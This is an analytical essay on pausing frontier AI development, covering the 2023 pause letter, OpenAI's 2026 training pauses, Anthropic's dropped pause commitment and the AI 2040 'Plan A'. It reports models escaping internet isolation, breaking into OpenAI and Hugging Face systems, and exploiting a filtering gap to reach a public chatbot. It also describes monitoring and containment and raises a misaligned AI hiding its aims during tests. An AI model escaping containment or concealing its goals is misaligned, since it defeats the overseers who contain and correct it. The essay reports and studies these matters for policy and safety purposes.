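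The letter's central demand was that developers use the pause to write the shared protocols. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies have much in common, including conditions for halting development, but that each company takes its own approach. Serious work on joint practices started late. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* set out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents act without authorisation. These include keeping evidence, shutting the activity down and notifying the government.

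Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its priorities the same month in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. The institute wants to help the industry write better practices but does not seek to make them mandatory. OpenAI has likewise promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. These efforts resemble an early version of what the letter called for within six months.

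Some binding rules exist. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. But neither requires developers to show that a system is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard the letter set for its protocols.

The letter's supporters got some of the time they wanted anyway. No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in the following six months, and in April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied that the company was training GPT-5. During that period, seven companies made voluntary safety promises at the White House, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy on scaling up AI safely. Those were real steps, but no shared, audited safety protocols appeared. Supporters can fairly object that this was not a pause. Companies kept buying chips and preparing larger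 models, and engineers who expected to resume racing at any moment had little reason to put safety first.

The list's wording may also have mattered. It called for developers and independent experts to write the protocols together, but it did not specify what counted as adequate funding or which items had to be ready before training resumed. A laboratory that paused training for six months and accomplished nothing would have complied with the main request. ChatGPT had also already alarmed many politicians, so it is hard to tell how much of the later progress would have happened without the letter.

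### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI model evaded the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI found that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy.

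OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed that the company had paused some training for two weeks. In September, OpenAI paused more of its work, but for slightly less time.

| | Pause announced in August | Pause of 20 September to 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible "Critical" rating | An agent in training reached the public internet |
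| What stopped | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Main changes | Stronger isolation from the internet, and monitoring of many more training runs and tests | Internet blocks in two more independent layers, and further attack tests |

The August pause was part of a longer slowdown. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it continued smaller ones, and many Astra workloads stayed paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. The company says the slowdown greatly set back its frontier research. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

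Under the August rules, the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff who can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes are expected to pause the activity. A real incident tested these rules on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and sent questions to a public chatbot.

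OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes the company has made since. 日本時事新聞's Japanese account of it, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), includes a timeline of the incident. The system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after that.

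So the August work had improved detection but had not closed the hole. In July, the internal service that the model was misusing crashed, and OpenAI began its security response only the next day. In September, the alert came well within the 30-minute target, but staff took far longer to stop the run than the 30 minutes the rules allow for serious alerts. OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This limits the technical delay, but people can still be slow to decide to give the order.

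IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI would not restart after the September pause until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further for weaknesses. During the pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. The paper acknowledges that such cases are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

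OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI had therefore fixed the known problem during the pause but had not found every similar one. Outside testing before the restart might have found more.

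A company can fix a known gap by stopping only the affected run, so much of the case for a wider pause is that it limits the damage from gaps nobody has found. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic held that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Two months later, it cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations after incidents such as the false police tip.

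Neither of OpenAI's pauses restrained its competitors or gave governments much time, since a legislature could have done almost nothing in 11 days. The pauses are evidence that a developer can repair its own controls quickly. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to pause again as AI develops, and that President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes".

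### Whether people act on warnings or deadlines

| Case | Time available | Task | Measured target | When most of the work came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 problem | 28 years from Bemer's warning | Repair each critical system | 100% by March 1999 | For US agencies, the last two years |
| Post-quantum cryptography | Ten years so far, with no fixed deadline | Replace specified algorithms | US target of 2035 | Research from 2016, adoption since 2024 |
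| 2023 letter | Six months requested, 44 months passed | Nine broad aims | None | Spread out, with joint practices only after the 2026 incidents |
| OpenAI's pauses | Two weeks, then 11 days | Close known gaps and test for others | Time limits for alerts and responses | During and soon after each pause |

Most people in these cases did not start serious work when they were first warned. American agencies sped up when the date was close and Congress was asking for numbers, and OpenAI acted after a model had already broken out. The main exception is post-quantum cryptography, where researchers and a few browser makers started early because their part required few resources and no one else's permission. Limits on nuclear tests, by contrast, could not begin until governments acted, even when detection was good enough.

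If people do most of their work shortly before a deadline, moving the deadline may postpone the work instead of adding to it. A model in which risk falls by the same percentage every year would then overstate the value of an extension. Interim targets can help, as the March 1999 goal did, by bringing some of the last-minute effort forward and leaving time to deal with what remains.

The three cases that named a task and measured progress toward a target achieved much of what they set out to do, while the letter, which had no target, achieved much less. But the tasks also differed in difficulty. Engineers can count unrepaired computers and test whether an agent still reaches the internet. Attaching a percentage to "robust AI governance" would not have made it that kind of task. The targets may have helped, or people may find it easier to set targets for problems they already know how to solve.

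Four cases are far too few to separate these explanations. If targets made no difference and one of the four was bound to disappoint, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the one without a target. The cases are also famous, and a fair sample would include forgotten warnings. Three of them concern repairs to computer systems, which are only a small part of readiness for transformative AI, and much of the evidence comes from the organisations that did the work.

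OpenAI expects to pause again, and it could better measure what the next pause achieves. Before pausing, it could publish a list of tasks and give METR or another evaluator the current measurements for each. The evaluator could repeat the measurements on the day training resumes and three months later, then compare the rate of progress with that of an ordinary month.

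## How delay can erode readiness

OpenAI's pauses lasted days. A delay of years would give institutions more time to prepare, but their preparations could also decay in that time, and the delay could provoke reactions that leave people less prepared than before. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He argues that they are plausible but does not estimate how likely each is, so most of the evidence has to come from other sources.

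### Overhang and missed lessons

An overhang is a stock of unused hardware or algorithms that lets capability jump when a restraint ends. It builds up if a pause stops large training runs while chip production and algorithm research continue. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year and algorithms kept improving threefold a year through a five-year ban, developers would resume with the equivalent of about 29,000 times as much computing power as they had when the ban began. If governments froze the number of chips and held algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, developers would resume with the equivalent of less than eight times as much.

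The larger number is probably too high, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train on them, and researchers need large training runs to test some new algorithms. No government has imposed such a ban, so nobody has observed how large the jump would be.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed plan for slowing AI through a deal between the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if the deal collapsed, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The plan's remedy is to destroy the data centres built since the deal. But each government would have to do this when it trusted the other least, and neither could destroy what its researchers had learned.

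A pause can also keep people from learning how weaker systems fail. OpenAI's faster alerts and AISI's tighter test environments both followed incidents with models that were not yet capable of causing a catastrophe. How much learning a pause prevents depends on what it stops. A halt to training leaves existing models in use, and Kokotajlo thinks those alone would transform society as much as the internet did. Withholding finished models prevents more learning. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures can keep up. This limits misuse, but outsiders also learn less about models the company can still use itself.

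### Work that moves elsewhere

If a pause covers only some developers, the others can take the lead. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic gave this reason in June for not stopping alone. It argued that a credible slowdown would require several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Amodei's estimate that American laboratories rarely lead one another by more than a few months, or China by more than six to twelve months.

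Exempting national security from a pause in AI development would push work into military programmes. Bostrom expects this to lead to more destructive uses, less openness and perhaps less competent alignment research. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how large a secret effort can grow under a treaty without inspectors.

Kokotajlo replies that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. This is plausible while Chinese companies are copying American techniques, but the effect would fade as they caught up.

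### Lost credibility, complacency and backlash

A successful pause and an unnecessary one can look the same afterwards, because no disaster follows either one. People may then ignore the next warning. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with higher false-alarm rates. An increase of one standard deviation in that rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

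Warnings about AI have not yet lost credibility in this way. No catastrophe followed the 2023 letter, but most Americans still think AI is developing too fast. Frequent incidents may have kept the warnings believable. A pause that prevented incidents would remove that support, so its organisers would need to announce its goals beforehand and let people judge it by them.

People become complacent when they believe someone has already dealt with the danger. After the 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground, public pressure for a complete ban faded, although the superpowers kept testing for more than 25 years. The US distributed about 85 million N95 respirators from its stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. An obvious remedy is regular public reporting, as in the campaign to fix the Year 2000 computer bug.

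Bostrom also fears a backlash in which AI companies band together, play down the risks and sideline safety researchers. In 2026 several company leaders did the opposite. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours. Parekh recounts that Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed and that Washington then called the idea a hoax. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's more detailed plan of 30 November met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, although *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. The companies' support still commits them to little, since no law yet makes them slow down.

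### Surveillance and decay

The longer a pause lasts, the more intrusive its enforcement has to become, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a dangerous model needs. Inspectors who begin with large data centres might eventually have to watch universities and then homes. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's plan, warns that stopping these algorithmic improvements entirely could require measures that look authoritarian.

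No country has tried such measures against AI, but some people already propose them. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's forum post wants penalties for sharing new research and, ideally, a ban on training to become an AI researcher. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would probably make the public worse at judging AI's risks. If so, a measure meant to give people more time to prepare would weaken one of the abilities they need that time to improve.

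Institutions also decay for reasons unrelated to a pause. In 2026 alone, the United States left the World Health Organization, New START expired, and the American centre for testing AI lost two directors. Astral Codex Ten calls the collapse of the deal the biggest risk of going too slowly, and notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. At 10% a year, the chance is about 35%.

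### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company's promises can weaken over time as well. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Amodei (2023) explained in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* that AI's general improvement is predictable, but when a model will gain a particular skill is very hard to predict. The policy therefore relied on conditions instead of dates.

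In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, 29 months after making it. That June, it argued that stopping alone would mostly change who leads. The same argument would have applied in 2023, but by 2026 Anthropic was one of the leaders and could have lost far more by keeping the promise. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the statement's organisers cited the decision to drop the commitment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from AI safety advocates whom the company once counted as its closest allies.

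Anthropic has since slowed down anyway. On 30 November it announced that it had postponed its next model's pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January at the earliest. According to Parekh, Amodei describes this and the company's other new steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic may be acting as cautiously as its old policy required, but outsiders can no longer say in advance what would oblige it to stop, so governments and competitors cannot plan around this safeguard. A law would be harder to drop than a company policy or an executive order.

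### What Plan A would do with ten years

*AI 2040* presents its main proposal, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

| Period | What happens | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The two countries control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centres that both can audit | Neither can race in secret |
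| Early 2030s | Companies publish their research and train stronger models, below a ceiling that both countries raise together | Outsiders can spot dangers, and other companies and countries catch up |
| Mid-2030s | Development stops at AI that matches the best human experts | Huge numbers of these AI systems work on alignment and other problems |
| About 2040 | Governments give AI they are certain is aligned the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows | Coups, wars and a collapse of the deal become less likely |

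The expert-level AI might be misaligned, so the plan relies on containing it. It runs in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor it, and people investigate anything suspicious. Meanwhile the economy roughly doubles every year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and a payment to every citizen replaces lost wages. If alignment is still unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

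Plan A addresses several dangers of delay. People keep using AI and learning from it, and the slowdown is meant to finish before the agreement decays. Plan A expects governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This may be optimistic, since Koopmanschap and Barten's figures leave about 5% of chips unaccounted for, although governments could search more thoroughly than outside researchers. Plan A also allows one to two years to prepare the monitoring technology, while Harack and colleagues allowed five.

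Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* welcomes transparency as a way to learn which practices are dangerous and stop them, but published research also helps anyone who wants to build a dangerous model. A critic who wanted to restrict publication points out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, spread because Google published it. The article answers that its plan also slows research on algorithms, though it can't take back a discovery that has already been published.

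The politics are harder still. The scenario has the United States make only good decisions while other countries act in their own interests, so it illustrates what a very well-governed country might do with ten years but gives little evidence about what a real one would do. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that offering China access to American research would attract it to the deal but make the deal unacceptable in Washington, and that China would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make computing visible to governments but has no procedures for making decisions. A reader of the original announcement asks why a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies.

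Others think ten years is too short. The AI Futures Project also describes a longer shutdown, called Plan S. One commenter who helped produce the scenario prefers restrictions on computing power that might provide 15 to 30 years. Another commenter would use a longer pause to raise human intelligence. An author replied that a large rise across the whole population was very unlikely even in 60 years, but conceded that Plan S might be better than Plan A. Kokotajlo is not sure that ten years would be enough, and doubts that people could solve alignment in that time without AI's help.

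The paper puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### The tools to slow down, and a speed limit

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 was more modest. It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary, and its signers included senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Building the tools doesn't stop anyone's work, so it creates no overhang and gives no one a reason to move abroad. Complacency is the larger danger, because a government could endorse the idea and never fund it.

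Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The essay proposes a law with five parts for companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess a model's risks before training or using it, as well as before release.
- Government or licensed testers could block its training or release.
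- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- Models above certain capability thresholds could go ahead only with matching gains in safety and security.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, while the proposed law would require 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of commercial pressure. If a company produces a new generation every six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8%, compared with 33–49% for the proposed law. The actual delay would be smaller, since older models could continue the research. The wait would matter more if AI made development much faster. If each generation had to help build the next, a 14-day wait would still allow up to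 26 generations a year, while 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six.

During its training delay, Anthropic moved staff from other work to security and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". Six weeks is substantial by the standards of the AI race, but it is too short for most of the institutional work that readiness requires.

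According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In August, Fortune (2026) reported his objection that an AI regulator would make models wait for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China, which would not adopt the same constraints.

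The charge has some basis. Rules that a leading company proposes may suit its strengths, and established companies can afford compliance more easily than new rivals. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June call for a slowdown came days after it reportedly filed to go public. But Amodei's law would exempt companies far from the frontier and let testers block Anthropic's own models. Whether the law protected Anthropic would depend largely on who set the thresholds and licensed the testers.

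Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticizes the plan in an earlier Amodei essay as too slow. That plan was to start with transparency laws and add stricter ones later, even though Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years. His new plan goes straight to binding limits, but Congress would still have to pass it.

### Ending on a date or on a target

A pause that ends on a fixed date is simple and hard to prolong by accident. But it ends whether or not anyone has used the time to prepare for transformative AI, and companies can spend it preparing to race. If a pause ends only when people meet stated readiness targets, those who want to resume have a reason to help meet them, but also a reason to weaken the targets or manipulate the measurements.

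| Proposal | When the restraint ends | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | After a fixed time, perhaps 60 to 90 days | Nobody needs to |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | When safety and security catch up | Government or licensed testers, if the law gives them this role |
| Anthropic's training delay | January, or later if safety progress falls short | Anthropic |
| Plan A's final stage | When governments are certain that AI is aligned | Unsettled |

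*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as ready to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress". That target is so loose that an outsider can't check whether the company has met it.

Bostrom thinks sensible criteria would be hard to specify precisely enough. Composite indices would be poor candidates, because rescoring a country can change its score by several points and publishing a plan can raise it. A suitable indicator would measure performance, respond to work done during the pause, and let outsiders test it without warning.

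| Possible target | How to test it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors find a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips | A third party hides one | Better algorithms make smaller clusters dangerous |
| Companies notice an unauthorised action by a model within a day | Evaluators stage such actions | Real incidents may be harder to spot |
| American and Chinese officials answer an alert within an hour | Either side holds unannounced drills | Officials may respond differently in a real dispute |
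| DNA suppliers refuse 95% of dangerous orders | Testers place disguised orders | The test covers only known dangers |

The DNA test is already practical. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the fragments.

No comparable test exists for alignment, on which Plan A's final stage depends. Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned AI might understand its situation and hide its aims until it no longer needed to, and current models already recognise many tests as tests. Governments could now make a pause depend on detection times or inspections, but a target for alignment would rest mostly on expert judgement.

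Adding targets also makes a pause more likely to overrun. If a pause has five independent targets and each has an 80% chance of being met within two years, the chance of meeting all five in that time is about 33%. Bostrom describes how a pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very sick, each new group may prefer to wait a little longer.

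Much therefore depends on who the judge is. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should police itself at all, given that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Invited evaluators such as METR are more independent but have no power to order a halt. A national regulator could have that power but might bend to political pressure. In a joint American and Chinese body, either country could block a decision.

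One way to limit these problems is to have independent evaluators publish the results and governments decide whether to resume. The agreement would also have to settle what happens if the governments disagree. If work resumes by default, a country that wants to race can end the pause by refusing an extension, but if the pause continues by default, a country that benefits from it can prolong it indefinitely by refusing to resume. A compromise would be to extend the pause automatically for a few months when a target is missed, require both governments to approve any further extension, and set a final date that only a new agreement could change.
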